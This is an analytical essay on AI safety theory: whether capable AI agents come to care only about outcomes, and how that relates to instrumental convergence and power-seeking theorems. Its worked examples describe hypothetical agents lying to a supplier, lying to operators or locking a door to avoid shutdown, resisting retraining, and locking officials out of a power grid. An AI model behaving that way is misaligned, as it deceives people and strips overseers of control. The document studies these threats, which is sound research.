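# Whether strong optimization selects for goals over future world-states rather than over conduct

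## Goals about future states and preferences about conduct

An agent can judge its plans by how the world will be afterwards, by what it will do along the way, or by both. The difference matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the worry in that field is about agents that care only about results, because almost any result is easier to reach with more money, more influence and no off switch. This claim is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Some researchers expect very capable AI systems to end up caring only about results. Others think such a system could also care how it behaves, keep caring, and still do its job well.

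Suppose a clinic asks two software agents to get it 500 vials of insulin by Friday. Each can falsely tell the supplier that patients are already in danger, which will bring all 500 vials, or ask honestly, which will bring 450. The first agent counts one point per vial and nothing else, so it lies. The second also subtracts 100 points for telling a lie, so it scores the lie at 400 and the honest request at 450, and asks honestly. If asking honestly would bring only 300 vials, the second agent would lie too, because the lie would still score 400. An agent with an absolute bar on lying would not lie for any number of vials.

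A further plan, three days of phone calls, would also bring 500 vials. If the lie left no trace, the clinic, the supplier and everyone else would be in the same position by Friday under either plan. The agent that wants only vials would then be indifferent between the lie and the phone calls, while the agent that minds lying would still prefer the calls.

### The terms, and a test for them

A *world-state* is how the world is at one time, excluding how it got that way. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions. An *outcome goal* ranks plans only by the world-states that exist after the agent has carried them out. A *conduct preference* ranks plans at least partly by what the agent does while carrying them out. A *mixed agent* has both an outcome goal and a conduct preference and uses both to choose plans, like the agent that wanted vials and preferred not to lie.

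*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay on why it may be hard to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, makes nearly the same distinction. Steven Byrnes calls a preference "consequentialist" if it concerns the expected state of the world after the course of action is over, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens in the meantime. Byrnes calls the outlook of an agent with both kinds of preference "impure consequentialism". The term "outcome goal" is plainer and avoids confusion with consequentialism in moral philosophy, which is a theory of right and wrong. An outcome goal can concern more than one date. Somebody who wants a forest standing in 2100 and again in 2200 has an outcome goal, as long as what they do between now and then doesn't matter to them for its own sake.

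Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, turn the distinction into a formal test. It uses mutual information, written MI(x; y | z), which measures how far learning x reduces an observer's uncertainty about y when the observer already knows z. Let *a* stand for the agent's early actions, *s*₀ for the states around them and *s*₁ for the states some time later. Let *g* stand for whether the agent achieved its outcome goal, *c* for whether it kept to its conduct preference, and ε for some small number. An outcome goal then satisfies

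MI(*a*; *g* | *s*₁) ≤ ε

and a conduct preference satisfies

MI(*s*₁; *c* | *a*, *s*₀) ≤ ε.

Once an observer knows the later state, also knowing the actions tells them almost nothing more about whether an outcome goal was met. For a conduct preference, how things turned out adds almost nothing once the observer knows the actions and their immediate setting.

In the clinic example, suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to lie or make an honest request, and that all 500 vials have a 50% chance of arriving either way. Assume again that a lie leaves no trace.

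| What counts as success | What the actions add, given the later state | What the later state adds, given the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 vials arrive | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The agent tells no lie | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 500 vials arrive and the agent tells no lie | ½ bit | ½ bit |

The half bits come from averaging two cases. If the vials failed to arrive, the joint standard has already failed and the actions add no information. If they did arrive, whether the standard is met depends only on whether the agent lied, which is worth a full bit. A mixed standard therefore fails both tests, as it should. Gillen and Barnett allow for such combinations and give the example of chess, where the rules restrict the moves and checkmate defines the win.

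Their examples of conduct constraints are varied: always acting kindly, always following a certain procedure, the human disgust reaction, fear of heights, and the prohibition on killing. They also describe tasks as more or less outcome-oriented. For example, telling someone to bake a cake and letting them work out the steps is more outcome-oriented than giving them exact instructions.

The test has two qualifications. First, the mutual information is relative to an outside observer with an approximate model of the AI, so two observers could get different answers. Second, the later states are meant to cover the facts relevant to the goal, rather than the entire state of the world. This restriction matters a good deal, as the logbook case below will show.

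### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

Well-known arguments, called coherence arguments, seem to offer a way to infer an agent's preferences from its behavior. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices fit no consistent ranking will waste its own resources, so a highly capable agent, which presumably wastes little, should look like one that maximizes some consistent measure of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized these arguments in AI safety with a story about pizza.

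A customer with an onion pizza pays a cent to swap it for a pineapple one. The customer then pays a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom and another cent to swap back. After fifty rounds of these last two swaps, the customer is a dollar poorer and has the same pineapple pizza. Economists call this a money pump, and it looks self-defeating.

Byrnes replies by supposing that the customer does not care about pizza and simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. A hundred trips for a dollar is then cheap entertainment, and the customer has made no mistake, even though the trades are the same. They count as self-defeating only if one assumes that the customer has a goal about the outcome, namely which pizza ends up on the table. Byrnes therefore complains that the argument "begs the question" as a case for agents that care purely about outcomes.

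Coherence arguments have force for an agent whose preferences are already specified. Someone who cares only about which pizza they end up with should stop trading. But a list of trades could never show that the customer cares only about that.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, generalized the point with a utility function U(*h*, *a*), where *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is the next action. U is 1 if *a* is what the agent would in fact do after *h*, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps the agent's own behaviour scores 10 and any departure from it scores less, so every agent maximizes its own U, even a robot that only twitches. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have a utility function that rates that history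 above every other.

An agent's coherence alone doesn't show that it pursues outcomes, though this doesn't mean that capable agents are safe. The inference needs a further premise, such as that no realistic training process would produce an agent with values as contrived as Shah's U. That is quite possibly true, but the conclusion then rests on a claim about training rather than on coherence.

Moral philosophers had met the same difficulty years earlier. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Critics cite cases such as the judge who convicts an innocent man to prevent a riot. The defender can respond that convicting the innocent is itself a very bad outcome. James Dreier gave the general method in a 1993 passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), which is to take whatever features of an action a moral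 theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, no amount of other good can offset it.

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the recipe works for any plausible nonconsequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentializing* applies it to the Ten Commandments by ranking outcomes in which the agent keeps them above outcomes in which the agent does not. One can also do the reverse and "Kantianize" utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure over pain, by stipulating that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure over pain. If any theory can take either form, we learn very little about a theory from its form. Dreier drew roughly that conclusion, holding that a theory and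 its rewritten counterpart are mere notational variants, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

The rewriting takes some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise by breaking one of his own. If broken promises are simply bad consequences to be minimized, Abe should break his, which conflicts with common sense. To match common sense, the rewriting must let Abe rank his own broken promise as worse, from his standpoint, than two broken by other people. The same point applies to artificial agents. "Do not lie" and "make the number of lies as small as possible" sound alike, but an agent with the second aim will lie whenever one lie prevents two.

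Brown shows that the device has limits. Three kinds of theory do not fit a strict definition, which requires one ranking of possible worlds that every agent ought to maximize. Some set different aims for different people, as common sense does with Abe. Some allow dilemmas in which every option is wrong. Others permit options that are less than the best. Brown's example of the third kind permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best one available. If the available worlds have well-being of 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96 and the theory forbids the 80. If they have 100, 80 and 60, the threshold is 80 and the theory permits the 80. The theory permits the 100 in both cases but the 80 only in the second, and no single ranking of worlds can yield both verdicts.

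Brown's result about ethics is real, but it gives little help to someone trying to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Brown's example requires the same world to appear in two different sets of options. Shah defines utility over whole histories, and a history can include the options that were available. If it does, the same history never appears in two different sets.

Rewriting a theory in this way can also leave something out, even when it gets every verdict right. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks the more important question is whether anyone should do it, supposing that they can. Paul Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, is sure that they should not. He attacks the view that to want to act is to want *that one's act happen*, as though it were one more event in the world to arrange. His complaint is that this replaces reasons for acting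 with reasons to bring it about that one acts. Even if one doesn't accept all of Hurley's case, these two kinds of reasons could favor different actions in a planner. An agent that wants to keep a promise has a reason to keep it, but an agent that wants there to be events of its keeping promises might have a reason to make many easy ones.

The dispute should therefore be understood as being about the preferences an agent uses to plan, meaning what it represents and weighs when it chooses between courses of action, and not about a formula that someone could fit to its behaviour afterwards.

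This matters because agents with the same record can go on to do different things. Suppose the clinic's two agents have each handled a hundred orders, and on every order honesty happened to bring in the most vials, so both agents were honest. If a lie would bring in fifty more vials on the next order, the agent with the outcome goal will lie and the other will stay honest. An agent that wants only vials may also be honest with a supplier it expects to need next month, but stop being honest once it expects no further dealings or no chance of being caught. In practice, most evidence about what an agent plans with will still be behavioural, but it has to come from situations in which the rival hypotheses predict different behaviour.

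A conduct preference in this sense helps guide the agent's planning. Byrnes objects to a common picture of such preferences as "rules that the AI grudgingly follows, while searching for loopholes". For example, a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a preference about conduct, and may use a great deal of intelligence and creativity to satisfy it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a logbook records everything an agent does, and the agent cares only about what the book will contain in 2050. This is formally an outcome goal, because the book's contents in 2050 are part of the world-state in 2050. Yet the agent seems to care about its conduct in the meantime. The case comes from the forum discussion of Byrnes's proposals, and Byrnes responded by looking at two extremes.

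If the agent can alter the book, it gives up less by forging a clean record than by behaving honestly. In the clinic example, if forging an entry takes effort worth ten vials, an agent that wants vials and a book with no lies in it nets 490 by lying and forging, against 450 for the honest request, so it lies and forges. The mixed agent gains nothing by forging, because forgery does not undo the lie. At this extreme, caring about the book looks like any other outcome goal.

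If the book is perfect and nobody can alter it, the only way to a clean record is to behave well. The preference about the book then leads to the same choices as a conduct preference, so it is more natural to call it one and treat the book as a detail of the agent's design. This fits the formal tests, because the actions determine what a perfect book contains and can be inferred from it, so a preference for clean entries passes both. Real records lie between the extremes. Actions leave many traces, and altering all of them consistently would be hard, but an agent would usually need to alter only those that bear on its goal.

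If the laws of nature run backwards as well as forwards, the exact arrangement of every particle in 2050 fixes everything that happened before, so a preference for never having told a lie corresponds to some extremely complicated ranking of such arrangements. Byrnes reasonably treats this as a technicality, since no agent could plan with that ranking. It also gives Gillen and Barnett a good reason to restrict their later states to the facts relevant to the goal. If a later state included every trace of the past, the agent's actions could always be inferred from it, and every preference would count as an outcome goal.

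The other hard case involves two preferences that sound almost the same, wanting people to *remain* in control throughout and wanting them to *end up* in control. Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid for ten years. One plan lets officials overrule it every day and saves 100 million dollars. Another locks them out in the second year, saves 140 million, and returns control to them in the ninth. Officials are in control at the end of the tenth year under either plan. An AI that wants savings and wants people to end up in control will lock them out. One that wants people to remain in control throughout will not, provided it values their control over those years at more than 40 million dollars. A ranking of world-states in the tenth year can't express this difference if the states are described without their history. Byrnes has sketched a planner that scores plans on how well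 they fit the phrase "the humans will remain in control" as well as on their results.

A preference that people remain in control is partly about the state of the world, not only about the agent's own conduct. If a third party tried to seize the grid, an AI that cares about people's control at every moment would have a reason to stop the attempt, perhaps by force, whereas one that cares only about never taking control away from people itself would have no such reason. Designers who want an AI to have preferences about conduct will have to decide which of these they mean.

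### Four claims that are easy to run together

Much of the disagreement over whether capable agents will care about outcomes comes from people defending different claims, some much stronger than others. In rising order of strength, they are:

1. Capable agents can plan towards outcomes.
2. Capable agents have some outcome goals.
3. These outcome goals are long-range standing goals. A *standing goal* is one that the agent keeps across tasks, as opposed to one that it takes up from an instruction and then drops.
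4. Capable agents have no other preferences.

None of these entails the next. A route planner finds a route to any address someone types in, but it would be odd to say it wants anyone to arrive. An assistant might pursue a delivery persistently on Tuesday and have no interest in deliveries on Wednesday. How far ahead a goal reaches also matters. An agent whose preferences concern only the next five seconds, and change every five seconds, formally has outcome goals but would hardly seem to be pursuing an aim. And a person may work for decades towards a long-range goal, such as curing a disease, and refuse throughout to falsify data.

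Most people in this debate agree on more than its heated tone suggests. Gillen and Barnett argue that any AI able to do difficult and novel science must choose its actions roughly for the outcomes they produce. But they add "often subject to non-consequentialist constraints" in the forum version of their report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, and they deny that such an AI must act by any means necessary. The danger they describe comes from an AI that has the wrong outcome goal and lacks the constraints its makers intended.

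Byrnes strongly expects superintelligent AI to have some preferences about outcomes, and thinks it could have other preferences too. Byrnes interprets Yudkowsky as expecting, as a strong default, that such AI will care only about outcomes, but later added a note that one reader disputes this interpretation. Whether or not Yudkowsky holds this view, the claim that capable agents will have no other preferences needs the most argument. Showing that outcome goals are useful is not enough, because an agent with both kinds of preferences has outcome goals too.

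Byrnes gives three arguments, each describing a process that might select for agents that care only about outcomes. The training argument is that training favours whichever systems earn the most reward, and that in the limit these will be systems that pursue only reward or whatever earns it. The competition argument is that agents that care only about outcomes will beat agents that also care how they act. The reflection argument is that when an agent with both kinds of preference thinks them over, its outcome goals will displace its preferences about conduct. On this argument, conduct preferences lack *reflective stability*, meaning that an agent that held them would not choose to keep them if it could change itself.

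## Which preferences give reasons to seek power

Those three arguments would matter much less if goals about outcomes were harmless. The case that such goals are dangerous rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom then put in its standard form. Bostrom listed five means that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. Later writers added power and, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, "optionality", meaning keeping many future goals within reach.

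If the clinic's insulin agent cares only about the number of vials, it has a reason to seek a bigger budget and to avoid being switched off before Friday. A preference against lying gives it no reason to do either, since it can't lie while it is switched off.

### What the theorems count

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. They hold the layout of the environment fixed and ask how many reward functions would make a given action best.

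They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let R(*s*) be the reward for being in state *s*, let V\*(*s*, γ) be the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, and let E be the average over a range of reward functions. Then

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns a total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

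These averages depend on which reward functions one considers likely, so the main results use a count instead. If an agent could end up in any of four states, one of which is being off, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to those states. Being off gets the top reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. The theorems generalize this by showing that if the options available after one action include a relabelled copy of the options available after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

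If an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, and shutdown is a single state it can never leave, then most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's layout but ignoring its score. Dying leads to one frozen screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

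The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally, that the environment is finite and fully visible, and that the options match up in the required way. "Most" means most rearrangements of a reward function, all counted equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would hoard resources at others' expense. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality, showing that it is enough for a decision process to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it towards different results.

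Alexander Turner, the lead author, now considers the original picture a poor guide to real AI systems. Training uses reward to adjust a network, and the network need not adopt reward as a goal. This is a serious objection to using the theorems as forecasts, but they still apply to an agent that has goals over states, however it acquired them.

### One choice, counted three ways

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or continue, and two further steps follow. If it accepts, the world is in the state "off" at both steps. If it continues, it can bring about any of three states at each step. Suppose also that each item the agent might care about has a random utility, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Every item is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that continuing is best equals the share of items that continuing makes available.

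| What the random utilities attach to | Items after shutdown | Items after continuing | Chance that continuing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The sequence of states | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| The sequence of button presses, with three buttons that still count after shutdown | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the agent's presses after shutdown have no effect on the world, but its utility still depends on which buttons it presses.

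The table shows why some commentators say that preferences over trajectories remove the incentive to seek power, while others say that they increase it. In the forum discussion of Byrnes's proposals, for example, one participant objected that Turner had found more power-seeking with trajectory preferences than with state preferences. The objection is correct if a trajectory is a sequence of states, since the chance then rises from 3/4 to 9/10. If a trajectory also includes the agent's actions, the chance can fall to 1/2.

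Turner's own posts give the same ordering, with strong convergence for utilities over histories of what the agent observes, moderate convergence for rewards attached to states, and none for utilities over histories of actions and observations together. The best behaviour under a utility of this last kind typically looks like random twitching. The result for state rewards also matches the example. If the rewards add up over time, the agent goes to the best state and stays there, so the chance is again 3/4.

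But the 1/2 depends on the odd assumption that an agent can go on pressing buttons after it is off. If it can't, only one history follows shutdown and the chance goes back to 9/10. The 3/4 also depends on what the final state includes. If it includes a perfect log of every press, even those after shutdown, each choice can lead to nine different logs and the chance drops to 1/2. So caring about actions does not by itself remove the incentive. In this count, the incentive disappears when shutdown leaves the agent as many options of the kind it cares about as continuing does.

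### How far ahead the goal reaches

A very short-sighted agent has little use for power. When γ is zero, the agent compares only the states that its actions lead to next. If each action leads to one state and rewards are random, the agent is no more likely to prefer one action than another. In the example, an agent that cares only about the instant after its choice is as likely to prefer the machine off as idling.

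With utilities over sequences of states, the chance that continuing is best after *n* further steps is 3ⁿ/(3ⁿ + 1), which is 3/4 for one step, 9/10 for two and 243/244 for five. With utilities over final states, the chance stays at 3/4 unless the extra time makes new states reachable, as it often would in the real world.

In one experiment, a chess program scored positions at random, yet versions that searched further ahead consistently beat versions that searched less far. The deeper searches favoured moves that kept more legal moves available later, because a branch with more end positions is more likely to contain an extreme score.

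Power also takes time to become useful. Suppose an agent makes 10 machine parts a day, but could stop for four days to take over a second factory and then make 30 a day. Either plan yields 60 parts by the end of day six. An agent whose goal ends on day five should keep working, and one whose goal runs to the end of the year should take the factory. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

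A short horizon isn't a complete safeguard, because an agent sent to buy milk still has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way back from the shop. But the large incentives to seek power come from long-range goals, especially ongoing goals that never count as finished.

### Honesty is not a random draw

A simple preference for honesty gives the same score to every history without a lie and lower scores to histories with lies. Suppose pressing one of the three buttons means telling a lie. An agent that cares only about not lying can avoid that button whether it keeps running or is shut down, so it is indifferent between the two. Utilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing such a tie, and nobody who wants an honest AI proposes to choose its utilities that way. The 1/2 and 9/10 in the table are therefore almost no evidence about an agent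 with this preference.

A mixed agent is more realistic. Give it random utilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1, for the four possible final states, and suppose it can avoid shutdown only by lying to its operator. If a lie costs the agent *c* units of utility, the chance that it lies is

(1 − *c*) − (1 − *c*⁴)/4.

With no penalty for lying, the chance that the agent resists shutdown is 75%. It falls to about 50% with a penalty of 0.25 per lie, 27% with a penalty of 0.5, and zero with a penalty of 1. A conduct preference can therefore block a route to power even though the outcome goal still makes power useful, but it blocks only the routes it covers. If the agent could also stay on by locking the door, a dislike of lying would not stop it, and the chance that it resists would return to 75%. This is why some proposals, such as the philosopher Elliott Thornley's, deal directly with preferences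 about shutdown.

Whether a conduct preference gives an agent reasons to seek power depends heavily on its wording. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the honesty of its whole future, scoring a point for every honest answer it will ever give. If it could give one honest answer at each of two remaining steps, shutdown would score 0 and continuing would score 2, so it would always prefer to continue. It would also gain from having more computers to answer on and from preventing anyone from retraining it. When it chooses what to do now, its later honest answers are results to be produced, much like vials of insulin. Its preference is therefore an outcome goal about honesty, and gives it reasons to seek power as other outcome goals do.

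Scoring each lie as minus one point and each honest answer as zero would remove the agent's reward for staying switched on, but the agent would still have a reason to resist retraining that might make it lie. An agent that considers only whether its next statement would be a lie has no such reason to stay switched on or to resist retraining.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, one can promote honesty by bringing about as many honest statements as possible, or one can simply be honest, and only the first calls for power.

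### How strong the tendency is

How far the thesis reaches is disputed even for outcome goals. Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligent agent, Sia, might have desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Every way the world could be has the same expected appeal to Sia, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes another. In a single choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either.

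Gallow finds modest biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The first arises because the expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over them, and averages are rarely extreme. When there are three or more acts to choose from, the one chosen is more likely to have an extreme value. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

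Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards more choices that Gallow finds comes from the same kind of counting as the 3/4 and 9/10 in the table, although his results seem to conflict with those figures. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, offered one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Nine of her ten possible plans begin by waiting, so if she picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, she will probably wait on the first day. Gallow doubts whether survival in the real world resembles this game. Keeping a new and disruptive agent alive might leave *more* to chance than ending its life, which would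 bias Sia against survival.

One forum critic objected that most random desires would make control over the future valuable, so most agents would seek it early. Gallow answered that there are more plans of that kind but they are less predictable, and that it is unclear which bias would be stronger. The critic replied that comparing one complete plan with another is the wrong comparison. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first move on better technology and then make 999,999 changes, each ten times larger. The agent has equally many actions to choose from either way and knows exactly what each will do, so neither of Gallow's two biases applies. Any particular plan of the first kind may be as likely to be best as any particular plan of the second, but nearly all of the best plans could still start with the technology. The critic is right about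 what needs comparing, though this doesn't settle how strong the tendency is in realistic choices.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more general version of the thesis. It defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

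Real choices are rarely this simple, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 can rule out the fourth in the first position, so it expects 1 there and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goal.

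The thesis predicts more when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Even then, whether the agent should try depends on what it expects if it doesn't. Suppose its utilities run from 0 to 1, near-absolute power has a utility of 0.95, and a failed attempt has a utility of 0. An agent that expects 0.4 from leaving things alone should try if its chance of success is above about 42%, but one that expects 0.9 would need a chance above about 95%.

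Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. Because such agents are possible, nobody can be certain that an agent will take any particular option. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. This argument is reasonable under complete ignorance, but it offers much less guidance about a system whose makers have trained it to dislike taking control.

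Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes finding power useful from being willing to cause a catastrophe to get it. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI agents would cause a catastrophe has to show that many of them would lack such scruples or have them too weakly to matter, not just that power would help them.

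Thorstad also challenges the counting itself. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 30 such states and continuing leads to only three, an agent with random utilities over final states has a 10/11 chance of preferring Dreamland. Designers could then easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland, provided the count is a good guide to behaviour. But if a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, the count was never a good guide to what it would do.

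Turner has accepted the first answer for a similar case. An agent that distinguished a vast number of "game over" states would tend to die at once, but how many states an agent distinguishes depends on its design. This answer is consistent, but it makes the prediction depend on the agent's design too. Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had the two values swapped, but it doesn't follow that this could easily have happened. Likewise, we can't infer how likely training is to produce a reward function that favours resisting shutdown from how many such functions there are.

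Thorstad is less convincing on why AI systems would have the right scruples. Part of the evidence is that when GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer to such a question and still act differently during a long task.

The bank example also supports both sides of the argument. Concern for others and a dislike of stealing hold most people back, but an agent that cares only about its vials has neither. Such an agent would accept a catastrophe to gain power whenever it valued the power more than what it would lose by trying.

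## Whether solving hard, new problems requires goals about outcomes

One reason to expect outcome goals in capable AI systems is that people want these systems to produce results that nobody yet knows how to produce. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett make this argument about tasks on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. It has four premises:

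1. The most valuable tasks for AI, such as large-scale new science, are ones that nobody yet knows how to do. People can therefore specify such a task only by its result.
2. Anyone who attempts such a task will meet many different obstacles that nobody could have foreseen.
3. No system can store a strategy for every obstacle in advance.
4. A system that succeeds anyway must work out its actions as it goes. To tell which actions will help, it needs some representation of the result.

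They conclude that such a system will behave roughly as if it chose its actions for their outcomes. For example, a walking robot that recovers from a poke but not from a hard shove fits this description to some extent.

The history of science supports the second premise. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells carry electrical signals partly because some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode. A plan written before anyone knew about these fibres could not have included their experiments. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling.

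The third premise rests on an argument from limited computing power. Suppose a project has 20 stages, any of 10 obstacles can arise at each stage, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. A complete table of responses would need more than 10²⁰ entries, while a system that works out each response when the obstacle arises has to solve only 20 problems. But if the right response depended only on the current obstacle, a table with 10 entries would be enough. The argument therefore applies only when obstacles interact or are new in kind, and both are common in research. A table can't cover a kind of obstacle its makers never thought of, but a system that has stored the desired result can at least try to work out a response.

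*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts-and-crosses players. One looks ahead through the possible games and picks the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically, but if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the player that looks ahead can adapt, while the other will keep using the old table.

People who can describe a cure only by its result can still add instructions about conduct, such as running no experiment without consent, which weakens the premise about specifying tasks. Gillen and Barnett accept that people can add such instructions, but expect constraints that are easy to state to be easy to get round.

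People could also direct the research one step at a time, so that no AI system would need to represent the final result. Gillen and Barnett reply that the person in charge would have to understand both the problem and what the AI still needed to learn, so the research would go little faster than human research does now. If that person just took the AI's advice about what to do next, the AI would be directing the work. This is a good reply, but it shows only that systems that aim at results will be faster and that people will therefore want them, not that the work requires them.

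### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had debated these questions online in September 2021. Ngo suggested that a mind could have a rough goal like obedience just as plausibly as the goal of making paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require very complicated behaviour, and a rulebook that worked as well as a planner would need an unmanageable number of entries. Ngo agreed that rules can't replace planning, but still saw no reason why a high-level goal about outcomes should be more natural than one about conduct, since an obedient agent could also plan how to do what it has been told.

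Ngo also asked whether a system that only wrote plans for people to read would be safer than one that acted. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is "the work you're trying to do", however it gets done. He had earlier described a hypothetical faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. Although the machine has no mind or desires, its outputs will kill its operators if that would lead to more paperclips.

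The clinic's insulin order shows why this is partly right. Suppose the agent only prints a plan, which a clerk then carries out. If the agent scores plans only by how many vials they obtain, it will print a plan that includes the lie. A clerk who follows the plan will tell the supplier the same lie the agent would have told. The clerk might notice and refuse, but few plans for solving hard problems would be so easy to check. In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that people cannot foresee all the effects of a plan that relies on things only the AI has figured out.

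This is a good reason to worry about any process that selects plans by their results alone, whether or not it wants anything, but not to think that a planner must select plans that way. Yudkowsky says that someone who proposes plans that don't lead to high-scoring outcomes would be left twitching at random on the ground. That shows that a useful planner must give some weight to results. But a planner that also subtracts 100 points for a lie still gives weight to results, and it will print the honest request.

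Ngo then distinguished a system that works out what would achieve a goal in a hypothetical situation from one that is trying to achieve a goal in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that the distinction makes sense and that the hypothetical planner might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and pointed out that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real world as its hypothetical. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Such a system may be possible in principle, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably drive blue cars too.

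The comparison is persuasive about abilities, since a system that can plan a research programme can probably plan other things. It is less persuasive about preferences, because a system that can drive a blue car may have no inclination to do so. Yudkowsky himself noted that one could ask for a system that can drive the red cars but refuses to drive the blue ones.

### What Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI would care about

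Yudkowsky asked readers of the exchange not to present any single point as his main argument, because what he says depends on what the other person disputes. People have disagreed about whether he thinks advanced AI would care only about future states of the world. Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky seems to expect this, at least as a strong default. In a forum discussion, Gillen objected that none of the texts Byrnes had linked to supports that reading, and that Yudkowsky might well accept that an AI could have preferences about future states and about other things.

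Byrnes pointed to Yudkowsky's essay on coherence, which considers whether an AI would visibly act against its own preferences. Byrnes argued that an observer could see this only by assuming that the AI cares about outcomes, since any behaviour fits some preference. Gillen replied that the essay states or clearly implies what the person in each example wants. In one example, the person cares only about how many lives are saved. The essay also allows that people may value the feeling of certainty they have while deciding, which is not a preference about results. Another participant thought that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover the whole history of the world, not just its future states. Byrnes was not persuaded, but he stopped repeating the claim and added a caveat to the essay in which he had made it.

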